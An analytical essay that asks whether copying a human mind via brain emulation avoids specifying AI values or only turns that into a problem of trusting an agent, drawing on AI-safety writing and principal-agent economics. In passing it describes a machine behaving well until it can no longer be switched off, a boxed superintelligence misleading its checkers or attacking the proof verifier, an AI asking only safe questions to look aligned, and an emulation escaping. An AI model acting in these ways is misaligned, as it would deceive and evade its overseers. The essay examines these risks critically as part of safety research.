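# Does copying a human mind solve the problem of specifying values, or turn it into a problem of trusting a person?

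## The two problems, and what a brain emulation is

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to copy a mind. Engineers would scan one person's brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it on a computer, where it would think and act as that person would. Nobody has done this with a human brain. The idea still appeals to some people who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from harming the people who rely on it, because it seems to skip the hardest step, which is specifying the machine's goals. Designers who build a very capable machine from nothing have to give it goals, and people are poor at stating their goals precisely. A copied person would already have human goals.

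How much we gain by copying a human mind instead of specifying values depends on two problems that developed in separate fields. AI researchers study how to state what people want to a machine that will follow the statement literally, and economists study how to get good service from someone who understands the request but has interests of their own.

### Stating what people want

The value specification problem is the problem of stating what people want precisely enough that a powerful optimizer given that statement as its goal does what they want. An optimizer here is any system that searches for the actions that score highest on some goal. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) observed in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that an optimizer given the goal of minimising human suffering would probably look for a painless way to kill everyone, since a world without humans contains no human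 suffering.

The natural response is to write a better goal. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, considered several and found problems with each. If the goal is pleasure, the most efficient plan may be to fill the universe with tiny digital minds, each repeating one maximally pleasant experience. Specifying human pleasure doesn't help much. Neuroscientists describe pleasure as a kind of gloss that certain brain regions add to a sensation, so an optimizer could rewire people to feel that gloss while lying motionless on the ground. Satisfying people's desires is also a flawed goal, because one person's preferences often contradict each other, different people's preferences conflict, and it may be easier to change the desires than to meet them. Rules are no better, because two rules can conflict and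 any list leaves cases out.

All these outcomes come from two properties, great power and literalness, which Muehlhauser and Helm gave to an imaginary "Golem Genie". It is named after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly what its master tells it (one golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper). Because the genie is so powerful, it reaches its goal by methods that nobody expected. Because it is literal, it acts only on precise rules and values, with no common sense to fill the gaps. The problem would be smaller if either property were weaker. People can catch and correct the mistakes of a literal but weak machine. A powerful helper that understood what people meant could manage with rough instructions, as most of us count on other people to do.

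I don't think these examples prove as much as they are sometimes taken to prove.

They show that philosophers' existing theories go wrong, which leaves open whether a better statement exists. *Superintelligence 14*, a post written for an online reading group, points out that the failures so far come from a few people spending a small part of their time on the question, and that nobody knows what a thousand researchers would produce in a decade. Pessimists answer that value is fragile, meaning that a specification that is very nearly right may be worth almost nothing, like a phone number with one wrong digit. People disagree about how far that holds. Muehlhauser and Helm also had in mind a machine with an explicit utility function (a formula that assigns a value to each possible state of the world). The problem is most severe for that kind of machine, because somebody has to write the formula.

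### Copying a mind without understanding it

Muehlhauser and Helm limited their argument to de novo AI, which is AI that people design or train from scratch, and left out machines based on a human mind. Others had already written about that possibility, which enthusiasts call uploading. It was an old theme in science fiction when the economist Robin Hanson asked what would follow if it arrived before human-level AI. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that designing intelligence might prove harder than modelling small pieces of brain, such as single cells or synapses, and wiring the models together. He compared the job to porting a program, or moving it to a new computer language: "One can port software without understanding it", provided one understands the language. After a 2007 workshop at Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out an engineering roadmap for the idea in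 *Whole Brain Emulation*. Neither work was meant to make AI safe. Hanson wrote mostly about wages and population, and the workshop deliberately left out ethics and social consequences.

The roadmap rests on the same hypothesis as Hanson's comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that to run a brain, engineers would need a database of its low-level parts and connections, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They wouldn't need to know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is, or how the whole produces intelligence. If the hypothesis holds, engineers could copy a person's kindness or ambition without being able to find either one in the data. This makes the method attractive to people who have given up on writing values down, but it is also a reason for unease, because nobody could check the copied values by reading the file.

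Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished emulation from simulation. Suppose a system's state at time t is x(t), and it changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. The system's output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A program that has learned to write letters in somebody's style might pass the test for simulation on letters and fail it on everything else. An emulation should behave like the original even in untested situations, because it reproduces the process that produced the behaviour.

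Brains probably don't satisfy the strict definition. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that met this standard would do something the original (the biological human whose brain was scanned) might well have done, though not exactly what the original would have done.

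An emulation is software that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to think and act as its owner would. The mind that exists when the software runs is an emulated person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to upload first, assumes that this person inherits the original's traits and then diverges as she has her own experiences. The inherited traits are a reason to vet the original, but vetting might not be enough because the emulated person can change. Whether engineers can make such a copy is a separate question, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available methods.

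### Getting somebody else to act for you

Suppose the owner of a restaurant moves abroad and hires a manager to run it. The owner is the principal, and the manager is the agent, who is meant to act on the owner's behalf. The manager knows things the owner can't see, such as which supplier gives the best price and how busy the restaurant was on Friday. She also has her own interests, and might prefer a quiet evening to a busy one or want to give the fish order to a cousin. The principal-agent problem is how to get an agent with private knowledge and interests of their own to serve the principal.

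The problem arises only when the manager's goals differ from the owner's and she knows things he doesn't. If she cared about exactly what he cares about, her private knowledge would be an asset to him. If he could see everything she sees and does, he could object to the fish order. An explainer from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) makes the same point with a hired house-hunter, who wants the fee, won't have to live in the house, and can lie about how many houses he looked at. It also lists some familiar remedies, such as paying managers in shares, so that they gain when the owners gain, and setting up oversight to catch bad behaviour. Economists have a formal theory of when such remedies work.

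The owner's problem has little to do with how precisely he states his instructions. He can say "run the place well" and the manager will know what he means, including that she shouldn't raise profits by serving spoiled fish. She has the common sense that the Golem Genie lacks. But her understanding doesn't assure him that she'll act on it when he is two thousand miles away. Unlike an optimizer that fails its makers because its goal was badly written, a disloyal manager fails the owner even though his instruction was clear enough.

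### Bostrom's two agency problems and four methods

Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, brought the two lines of thought together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that building a machine far more intelligent than any human raises two agency problems, one after the other. In the first, a project's sponsors must get the engineers they hire to work in the sponsors' interest. This is the same problem as in the restaurant example, with more money at stake, and Bostrom expected ordinary management to handle it through measures such as background checks, independent auditors and records of who changed which code. In the second, the humans must get the machine itself to serve them. He called this the control problem and thought it needed new techniques. An employer can usually learn something from an employee's track record, but a machine capable of strategic planning could behave well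 for as long as its makers were able to switch it off, so good behavior during testing would be weak evidence of how it would act later.

One family of techniques limits what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet. The other shapes its motives, and Bostrom listed four methods for doing so. Direct specification means writing the rules or goals down. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a commentary by the legal philosopher John Danaher, illustrates the danger with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not, through inaction, let a human come to harm. Humans come to harm all the time, so a powerful robot might put everyone into an artificial coma. Domesticity means giving the machine modest goals, such as answering questions while affecting the world as little as possible. Designers have to define "as little as possible" in a way that matches what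 people would count as a small effect. Indirect normativity means describing a procedure for working out the right values and having the machine carry it out, though a small mistake in the procedure could still be a disaster. Bostrom's example is to have the machine achieve what we would have wished for if we had thought long and hard.

The fourth method, augmentation, starts with a mind whose motives are acceptable and makes it more capable. Direct specification, domesticity and indirect normativity all require the designers to get a text right, though the text is shorter or more abstract for some of them. Augmentation has no such text, and the designers have to choose a mind instead. They can use the method only where a suitable mind already exists, which rules out an AI built from nothing and leaves humans, groups of humans and emulations.

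Bostrom was lukewarm about the idea. An imperfect copy might keep someone's intellect but lose part of her character, and motives that evolution cobbled together might not survive a great increase in ability. A cleanly designed machine, however alien, might at least be easier to inspect. Danaher was blunter, writing that augmentation might be wonderful with Florence Nightingale and a nightmare with Hitler, and that even a kind person, made vastly more intelligent, might conclude that human extinction is for the best. I find the risk with a kind person more troubling, since no sane project would choose Hitler.

 

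An emulated person fits under both of Bostrom's agency problems. She is a human being with a career and a reputation, so the sponsors could check her references as they would for any engineer. She is also software that might think much faster than her supervisors, and ordinary checks on employees assume someone who thinks at the same speed as everyone else and can't easily outwit the auditors.

### Mara

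Suppose a group of governments wants a programme to build safe advanced AI before less careful competitors build theirs. They choose a scientist named Mara and spend two years vetting her. Investigators interview her colleagues and former students, examine her finances, and put her through long exercises in which she has to make hard decisions. She does well. With her consent, engineers scan her brain and start an emulation that runs a hundred times faster than she does, and the governments put the emulated Mara in charge of the programme.

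*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue about a proposal by a researcher known as davidad, discusses a similar plan. People who work on AI safety would be uploaded and run faster, on the thought that a copied human might come with a better guarantee of good motives than a language model would. Mara does research too, but she also has the authority to decide what the programme builds.

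There are three views of what the governments have achieved. The most hopeful is that emulation removes the value specification problem. Nobody had to define harm or happiness for Mara, and when the governments ask her for an AI that treats people well, she knows roughly what they mean. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post on an internet forum, presents emulation as proof that a faster and more capable mind can share the aims of a slower one, because a copy of you would go on caring about most of what you care about. The post limits this claim to an emulation and its own original, and rejects the idea of "human values" as a single thing that a machine could share with everyone. Emulated Mara may be an excellent agent for Mara, but that doesn't make her one for the governments or for the several billion people who will live with whatever she builds.

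That gap leads to the second answer, that emulation turns the problem into one of trust. *3. Uploading*, from a series of posts on AI and ethics, argues this strongly. People who have human desires don't necessarily serve other people's desires, as the need for locks and the example of Stalin show. The post also argues that safe AI would have to come first, to police the uploads, which reverses the order of Mara's programme. One can doubt that conclusion and still accept the point about desires. On this answer, the governments have swapped a problem of wording for the restaurant owner's problem of trust, with an agent who is faster than the owner and can affect far more than a fish order.

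The third answer is that emulation postpones the problem. Mara's job is to build a de novo AI, which will need goals. Unless she puts copies of herself in charge of everything permanently, she will have to solve the value specification problem for that successor. She may be well placed to do it. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that emulated people would have to work out how to pass their aims on to more capable successors, but expects the work to go much better at a hundred times the speed, if the rest of the world can hold off building more dangerous systems in the meantime. Each calendar year would give Mara a century of working time. How much that helps depends on whether more thinking can solve the problem, and on whether Mara, after a century of work, still has the aims the governments hired her to pursue.

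## The argument that copying a person removes the need to specify values

On the hopeful view of Mara's appointment, nobody has to define harm or happiness for her because she already knows what they are. That view rests on a short argument:

1. A person acts on her values without ever stating them.
2. A faithful copy of a person acts as she would.
3. So a faithful copy of a person acts on her values, although nobody has stated them.

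This argument appeals to people who have tried to write goals down. When one of Mara's students falls ill before a deadline, she gives him another week. If a colleague asked for her rule, she would offer a rough one that failed on the next case, but she would still handle that case well. An emulation would copy whatever in her brain produces that behaviour, so nobody would need to write the rule down.

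The claim that people act on their values holds well enough for matters like deadlines. But Mara also acts out of tiredness, habit and the wish not to look foolish, and nobody knows how to copy her values without copying the rest. Like most people's, her preferences contradict one another, and a copy would keep the contradictions. Human decency has always come mixed with such things, and we mostly manage. The trouble starts with questions nobody has faced before, such as whether emulated people should be free to merge their memories with each other's. If governments asked emulated Mara this, she would have no settled value to act on. She would have to form one, and it might depend on whom she talked to that week. In the discussion under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, its author concedes something similar, guessing that even one person's values may not settle into a single stable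 set, and that where they settle depends on the person's surroundings.

The claim that a faithful copy acts as the original would needs qualifying, even if the engineers make no errors. A perfect copy of Mara does what Mara would do *in the copy's position*, and Mara has never been in that position. Her investigators watched a woman with a body, a salary and colleagues who thought at her own speed. In the forum post's example, an original forces her emulation to work constantly for no reward, and the emulation might try to escape and take back the life it remembers as its own. This would not be a copying error, since the original would probably have done the same in its place.

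Some values also refer to something different when a second person holds them. Philosophers call a thought indexical if what it refers to depends on who is thinking it, as with "I" or "here". Mara wants to be at her daughter's graduation. Emulated Mara would describe her wish in the same words, but there is only one daughter. Two people can have the same desire and be rivals because of it, like two candidates who both want to win the same election. The post's author admits to having such values, and wants to be the one solving mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, not merely for somebody to solve them. Engineers would have to "re-center" such values on the emulation, and the author thinks this can fail for people whose values are strongly indexical.

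The argument supports a narrower conclusion. A good copy of Mara would have values like Mara's, but centred on the copy herself, and would apply them to a life Mara never lived.

### Human values, and whom they serve

"Specifying values" can mean two things. One is giving a machine human values, so that it knows spoiled fish is bad for customers and would rather not serve it. The other is making the machine work for particular people. The two are easy to confuse in discussions of de novo AI, because the Golem Genie has no interests of its own. If its owners managed to state exactly what they wanted, it would have the right values and work for them.

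Copying makes emulated Mara's values close to Mara's, but the governments need the copy to act much as they want, and copying ensures that only if the biological Mara already did. The vetting may have given them good reason to think she did, but the scan can't make her more trustworthy than she already was. Similarly, if the restaurant owner copied his manager, the copy would know the suppliers and understand what "run the place well" means, but she would still want to give the fish order to her cousin.

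A commenter on the forum post suggested copying everybody. If engineers can train a network to emulate one person, the commenter argued, they can train one to emulate many people and eventually the whole population, and that network would hold a compressed version of human values. The author replied that a simulation of all humans doesn't have values. To get any out of it, somebody would have to specify a procedure such as a vote, along with rules for how the simulated people talk to each other and govern themselves, and the outcome would depend on those choices. This seems right, because choosing a voting rule means deciding whose wishes count and for how much, which is a way of specifying values.

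One proposal is instead to align one AI with each individual and let the individuals work things out. But *3. Uploading* points out that uploads aren't aligned with each other, because the people they were copied from weren't, so giving each person their own AI would leave humanity with the same political disagreements it has now.

### When the copy serves its own original

The gap closes in one special case, when the person copied is also the person to be served. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* defends only this case, and alignment here means that one machine pursues one person's aims.

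The author calls a faster emulation of a person an existence proof of alignment between a person and something more capable than she is, since the emulations of some people would want nearly the same things as they do. The author expects that both the original and the copy would still care about preventing human extinction, protecting the same family and friends, and learning the answer to a famous open question in mathematics. The author also expects that, as the copy, they would feel sentimental about the original, and thinks the original would root for the more competent copy. The author suggests that this may be essentially the *only* example of such alignment. The argument therefore contains two claims, that a copy is enough and that nothing else will do, and each has a weak and a strong form.

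| Claim | Content | The author's view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confident that it is true |
| Strong upload sufficiency | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even to the point of serving only what the original wanted before the scan | Roughly true of some people and not of others |
| Weak upload necessity | It is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless an emulation of her is at its core | Accepts it, having seen no other convincing plan |
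| Strong upload necessity | Nobody can build a perfectly aligned successor that isn't an emulation | Plausible, with a decent chance that it holds for nearly everyone |

Weak sufficiency is a modest claim, but it could matter a great deal. Suppose an emulation of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person became the most powerful agent in the world, with no rivals. The author expects that, if her basic needs were met, she would protect the person she was copied from, try to improve that person's life, and not let her successors take that person apart for raw materials. The author allows that incompetent handling could prevent this, for instance if she were run ten thousand times faster than everything around her until she went insane.

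The evidence for this is thin. It is mostly the author's prediction of how they would feel after a procedure that nobody has undergone. Even so, the weak claim is hard to doubt, since most people would not want a person with their own memories and face to come to harm.

The author admits that the strong claim is much shakier. Nothing guarantees that a person will cooperate with a copy of herself, and a torturer could probably turn almost any emulation against its original. If the person is uploaded only once, the emulation also goes on to have experiences she doesn't share, and it would have to keep studying her just to know what she now wants. The author suspects that in most cases the near-perfect agreement between the two eventually decays into caring a little, or sometimes into something worse.

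A commenter argued that their own values had changed over the past ten years, and that a copy running much faster would diverge much sooner. The author answered that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed and still feel protective towards their younger selves. The commenter attributed perhaps 70 percent of that endorsement to tautology, since we judge our present values by those same values, and another 20 percent to after-the-fact justification. The commenter thought only about 10 percent reflected real consistency, meaning that the earlier self would have approved of the change if asked in advance.

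The percentages are invented, but the test is a good one, and Mara's employers should want to apply it. If emulated Mara is pleased with how her views have developed after fifty years of thinking, that is very little evidence that the woman they vetted and hired would have been pleased too.

### Whether only a copy will do

The claim that only a copy will do matters for Mara's real job, which is to build something else. The post illustrates it with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine isn't told its goal and must infer it by observing and working with a human. To help Mara with many different tasks, the machine would need a better and better model of what she wants. It could leave out some details, such as how she bends her wrist when flossing, but the author expects that in any version that succeeded, the model would grow until it amounted to a full emulation of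 her.

Another commenter objected that any powerful program that deals with a person will end up with an accurate model of her, whether or not it works in her interest, just as a swindler studies his victim closely. The author replied that having a model of someone is different from making that model the core of one's decisions. This answers the objection but shifts the difficulty, because the designers must now make sure that the machine uses its model of Mara to do what she wants and not to get around her.

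The author considers several possible counterexamples. Altruists care about strangers whom they have never modelled in detail, though usually less than the strangers care about themselves. The author accepts as a possible exception that truly selfless altruists might be roughly aligned without being copies of each other, but doubts that any two of them would build quite the same ideal world. Parents love their children, but the author attributes much of their apparent agreement to parents shaping their children's values and children wanting their parents' approval. Friends are somewhat aligned with each other, and the author thinks the closeness of a friendship is largely a matter of how well each can imagine the other's mind, which would make friendship evidence for the theory.

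These replies set a very high standard, since the governments don't need an agent who is perfectly aligned with them. Good doctors and honest trustees serve people whose minds they know only slightly, and most of us would be delighted with a powerful AI as reliable as a good doctor. The author could fairly answer that a doctor works among other doctors and under laws she can't rewrite.

The post also considers getting useful work from a superintelligence without aligning it. People could lock it in a "box", send it mathematical statements, and use a carefully verified program to check its proofs. The author grants that this kind of setup might work in principle for an agent slightly smarter than humans, but can't see how anyone would verify that the boxed agent was only slightly smarter. The agent might fail to prove certain theorems in a pattern meant to mislead people, or attack the checking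 program.

If only a copy will do, then aligning an AI with someone amounts to copying her more slowly, hence the post's title. Without a brain scanner, one could run a program that learns about a person from her behaviour and biology, acting at each stage on its best guess about her interests, until it contained a complete copy of her. This raises a problem for the claim that a faithful copy acts as she would. Predicting a person is harder than running a model of her, because a prediction has to give probabilities to everything she might do, while one run of the model shows only one possibility. Training might therefore produce something *smarter* than she is that has learned to play her part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, compares it to an alien actress. The actress and the emulation would behave alike in familiar situations, but nobody could count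 on the actress in unfamiliar ones. The author accepts the argument and proposes making prediction easier by giving the learner recordings from the person's brain, and then older and older recordings as training goes on. The author also admits that the learner must not have to predict anything about the world outside the person, and doesn't know how hard that would be to arrange.

The strong necessity claim is a problem for Mara's programme whether it is true or false. If it is true, emulated Mara can't build a de novo AI that is perfectly aligned with the governments, or even with herself, however long she works, and could only make more emulations. If it is false, there is some way to align a powerful AI with people without copying anyone, and Mara is at best a fast way of finding it. The weak claim, that the task is only very difficult in practice, suits her employers best, since a century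 of work might be enough to complete it.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who has written about metaethics and AI safety for many years, asked in the comments why the author believed the strong necessity claim. Metaethics studies what moral claims are about, including whether any facts make them true or false. Dai suspected that the author was relying on an answer to that question without defending it.

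People's emotions, drives, vague moral intuitions, and circular preferences don't yet form a consistent set of preferences that a machine could act on. Dai contrasted two views of how they could become one. On the first, there are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn this raw material into preferences. On the second, there are no facts of either kind, and a person can only think about what she wants her future self or her machine to prefer until she makes up her mind, in a way that depends on her own psychology.

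If the second view is true, nobody can do the thinking for her, and running an emulation of her is the only way to find out what she would conclude. The necessity claim then looks plausible. If the first view is true, the claim fails, because someone could discover the correct method and build it into a machine that isn't a copy of anyone. Dai added that an emulated person might lack the philosophical ability to find the correct method, or might not care to look. So for many people, it could be impossible for an emulation to be a perfectly aligned successor, the reverse of what the post claims. Philosophers have long disagreed about these views and show no sign of agreeing, so Dai asked whether a safety plan should rest on one of them.

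The author replied that the second view is basically right. Human values are roughly as complicated as a human mind, so finding out what a mind values more or less requires running it. Some people have simpler values, such as a strict utilitarian who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible, but even he probably cares a little extra about himself and his friends, which makes his values complex again.

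The author also replied that the *plan* doesn't need the assumption. If there is a correct way to complete one's values, some emulated people may find it or build an AI that does, and they will have time to do so once the danger of extinction has passed. At worst, the first people uploaded should be chosen for their philosophical competence, so that they don't make a mistake permanent.

This second reply works as a defence of the plan, but only because it stops relying on the necessity claim. It also depends heavily on choosing the right people. Dai pointed out that philosophical competence correlates with atheism, so a group chosen for it wouldn't represent humanity and many people would oppose it. Whoever writes the selection criteria makes a decision about values before anyone is scanned, on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it. Dai also feared what someone with mistaken values might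 do with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. The author shared that worry, but gave priority to keeping everyone alive and didn't believe that "correct" values exist.

Dai preferred to pause AI development until people understand much better how philosophical questions get answered, and then to build an assistant that is extremely good at philosophy. Dai thought uploading carefully selected candidates was somewhat acceptable but a lot scarier, partly because power might corrupt them.

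### Making Mara smarter

So far emulated Mara is only fast, and the post's author expects that speed won't be enough. More hardware will make an emulation run faster, but the author guesses that human brains are inefficient and poor at improving themselves, so emulations would fall behind conventionally trained machines. Unless work on those machines stops, emulated Mara must either become more capable herself or build something that is. Either way, she faces what researchers call the tiling problem, which is how an agent can create a more capable successor and be justified in trusting it to pursue the same aims.

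Some improvements look harmless, such as software tools that emulated Mara writes for herself. The author counts something as a tool if its user understands why it works. A program that sorts her data, for example, wouldn't change her character. But the author doubts that tools will be enough, and says the emulation would also have to "become more rational" somehow. The author's main research, which isn't finished, is about how to do that safely.

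Here the value specification problem comes back. Suppose engineers offer to greatly enlarge emulated Mara's working memory, which holds whatever she is thinking about at the moment. Before the change, she takes promises to individuals very seriously. Afterwards, she can keep hundreds of consequences in mind at once, and she breaks promises more readily when the consequences favour it. Has she lost one of her values, or given up a crude rule that she needed only because she couldn't think of everything?

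Nobody can find Mara's values in the scan and check that making her more intelligent hasn't changed them. Asking Mara beforehand helps a little, but she can't follow the reasoning of the mind she is about to become. Asking her afterwards is worse, because she will judge the change by the standards it gave her. Somebody has to say which features of Mara are values and which are limitations. There is also no standard way to make a person more intelligent, so somebody has to choose among many possible changes without knowing which of them matter.

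This is an easier problem than the one Muehlhauser and Helm described. Their designers had to describe a good world from scratch, whereas Mara's engineers start with a working example and only need to specify what must stay the same. They can make a small change, watch what she does, and undo it. But small errors can add up over a long series of upgrades, and Mara, the person most able to notice them, is the one being changed.

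If emulated Mara builds a separate successor instead, she still has to specify its values, though she has more time to work on the problem. Steven Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), thinks that emulations themselves would still raise some of the worries that human-like AI raises, particularly about how they would behave once they were far more powerful than everyone else, or once new technology had changed the world they were used to.

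### Whether a good disposition is enough

Perhaps Mara's employers don't need to solve this. If she is a good person with sound instincts, they could let her change as she sees fit and trust that the result will be acceptable, even though they can't predict it. Similarly, nobody knows what the next generation will value or do with the world, but most people are content to leave the world to it. They approve of the process by which children grow up and take over, and don't insist on approving the outcome in advance.

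Byrnes has spent years on a version of this hope, though for AI that engineers build from scratch. He imagines that someone has worked out how the human cortex learns, built an AI on the same principles, and asked him how to give it good motives. He starts from the innate rewards that make people social. One, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. By itself, it could produce an AI that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips. Another, Approval Reward, makes it pleasant to think that people we admire think well of us, and over time it grows into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes hopes that this pride would restrain the simpler wish for everyone's pleasure. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights, a choice that engineers copying a whole person don't have.

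Byrnes presents the question as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist fears that the AI's wish for maximum pleasure would win slowly. The AI would obey social norms at every step while those norms shifted, without anyone intending it, towards accepting the drugged future. The optimist answers that the part of the AI that cares about being honest and cooperative could be smart and far-sighted enough to notice this pattern and object. Byrnes concludes that the failure is possible but not inevitable, and that avoiding it depends on getting the strengths of the different drives right. Nobody knows what the right strengths are. He also thinks that some good motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions.

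He admits that he hasn't resolved a dilemma. If the designers permanently fix certain values, such as the belief that torture is wrong, they rule out moral growth and may build an AI that breaks when the world changes. If they fix nothing, they can't reason about what the AI will want later. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable. The governments would face the same choice with Mara once they had any way to fix her values.

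Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's short post *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* bears directly on the hope that good instincts will last, though it isn't a reply to Byrnes. It concerns reflective stability, which is roughly a mind's ability to keep its goals while it examines and remakes itself. Benson-Tilsen argues that a highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge, and that gaining such knowledge involves deep change. During that change, strong drives towards various goals act on every part of the mind, including its concepts and structure, so most things in it don't last unless something makes them last. He concludes that anyone who wants a machine to keep the property of not killing everyone must know what sort of thing persists in such a mind.

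Benson-Tilsen is asking for an understanding of why a machine's goals would last, which comes before any mathematical proof that they will never change. People sometimes take this as a demand for such a proof, and he complains that everyone thinks reflective stability is about "getting guarantees".

A commenter found the argument too unclear to analyse, especially the steps from knowledge to deep change and from deep change to strong drives acting on everything. Another doubted that even a very capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen replied that he expects the parts we now think of as a mind's core to be overturned, probably quite soon, while whatever ultimately determines its effects on the world becomes stable in some important way. Nobody has yet observed a mind that could test this. A third commenter thought humans could avoid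 the problem by staying in charge of how an AI updates its goals, though this is harder when the AI is Mara and thinks a hundred times faster than the people reviewing her.

Benson-Tilsen's argument applies more strongly to Mara the more anyone changes her. Many adults learn a great deal over decades and still keep most of their character. If his argument is right, something must keep their character stable, probably the brain's fixed basic design and the company of other people. An emulation that runs faster keeps that design but may lose much of the company. If engineers keep improving the emulation, it loses the fixed design as well and becomes much more like the mind Benson-Tilsen describes.

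The comparison with the next generation is weaker for her too. The next generation's values are least worrying when its members can't do anything irreversible, but whoever builds a very powerful AI might be able to do such things. Parents and children also live alongside each other for decades, arguing, and power passes between them slowly. Emulated Mara could spend a hundred subjective years changing her mind between one annual review and the next.

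## What economic theory says about trusting an agent

Between annual reviews, the governments depend on Mara's goodwill. Roger Dearnaley thinks relying on it would be a mistake. He argued in *3. Uploading* that copies of people are no better aligned with humanity than people are.

Dearnaley defines a well-aligned agent as one that has no self-interested desires and wants to survive only so that it can go on helping. Even very good parents fall short of that. He grants that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, which makes them safer than a machine with an arbitrary goal. But he doubts ordinary law enforcement could restrain an upload that thinks faster than the police and is easy to copy or upgrade.

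His argument therefore combines a claim about motives with a claim about enforcement. The claim about motives is true but proves little by itself, since accountants have ordinary human motives too and most accounts are in order. Whether Mara's motives are good enough depends on what the governments can see and punish, and on how much she could gain by cheating them. Economists have studied these questions for decades, mostly in the cases of employees, salesmen and company directors.

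### Whose agent Mara is

Before asking if Mara is loyal, the governments have to settle whom she should be loyal to.

The copy could take orders from the biological Mara, whom it is most likely to care about anyway. But she didn't set up the programme and holds no public office. The governments would then be indirectly putting a private citizen in charge of advanced AI, and a rival who wanted control of the programme could threaten her.

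Another candidate is the project, which in practice means a board of officials or the state that provides most of the funding. Perfect loyalty to either could still be bad for everyone else. In the online dialogue *After Alignment*, Dearnaley and Seth Herd disagree about a similar case, a superintelligent AI that does whatever one organisation tells it. Dearnaley expects this to go very badly, in predictable ways, and thinks several such AIs in competition would be worse. Herd expects it to go well by default and thinks the owners would then have time to work out their ethics, but he doesn't give his reasons there, so the dialogue leaves the question open. The same question applies to a loyal Mara, because whether she did good would depend on the people she was loyal to.

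The most appealing instruction to give the copied person, to serve everyone, is incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why, drawing on work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. No coherent measure of society's welfare can rest only on each person's own view of how well off they are. Somebody has to make collective judgments about which values to pursue, and some people's values will lose.

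Suppose three governments must decide whether to publish the design of a finished AI, keep it among themselves, or destroy it. The first ranks publishing above keeping and keeping above destroying. The second ranks keeping first, then destroying, then publishing. The third ranks destroying first, then publishing, then keeping. Two of the three would rather publish than keep, two would rather keep than destroy, and two would rather destroy than publish. Whichever option Mara picks, a majority prefers another, so an order to do what the majority wants doesn't determine her choice. If she decides which two options they vote on first, and the winner then faces the third, she can get any result she likes.

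The governments hired Mara, so the simplest choice is to treat them as the principal. But they are also agents of their citizens, so even if Mara was faithful to them, she could pass on their failures to serve those citizens.

### What she knows about herself

Economists call it adverse selection, or hidden type, when an agent knows something about herself that the principal can't observe before they make an agreement. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains it with the market for used cars. Sellers know whether their cars are sound, but buyers don't, so buyers won't pay extra for quality. Owners of good cars then stop selling, and the bad cars remain.

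The governments are in the buyer's position, because a candidate who wanted the job for its power would have sat through the same interviews as Mara and probably prepared better. If the governments can't tell candidates apart, they may impose harsh terms on all of them, such as constant surveillance and no right to resign. As in the market story, the better candidates might then drop out, since a decent scientist with a pleasant life might refuse those terms while somebody who badly wanted power might accept them.

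A principal can respond by screening, which means designing terms that lead different types of agent to reveal themselves. An agent can also send a signal, as a car seller does by offering a warranty. Michael Spence, whose model Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, showed in 1973 that education could sort able workers from less able ones even if it taught them nothing. This works only if less able workers find the education hard enough to put them off. The vetting of Mara fails this test because two years of exercises are about as hard for an ambitious impostor as for an honest scientist, and the impostor expects a bigger prize.

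A better signal would be one that a loyal agent hardly minds sending and a disloyal one hates to send. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a machine's willingness to ask for human decisions might be evidence of its aims, because a badly aligned machine loses more, by its own standards, than a well-aligned one when people overrule it. They add that counting the requests wouldn't be enough, because the machine could ask often about matters where it already agreed with people and act alone where it didn't. Emulated Mara could do the same, and she would know better than her supervisors which questions were safe to ask.

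Neither method helps if Mara doesn't know her own type. In the models, the agent usually knows her type and hides it. A scientist who has never had much power may sincerely but wrongly predict that she would use it well. The governments can't find out by offering her better terms, though they might learn more by running copies of her in staged situations.

### What she does when nobody is looking

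The other kind of private knowledge is about what the agent does once hired. Economists call this moral hazard, or hidden action. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) explains that Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Oliver Hart, studied how employers should tie pay to results when they can't watch the work.

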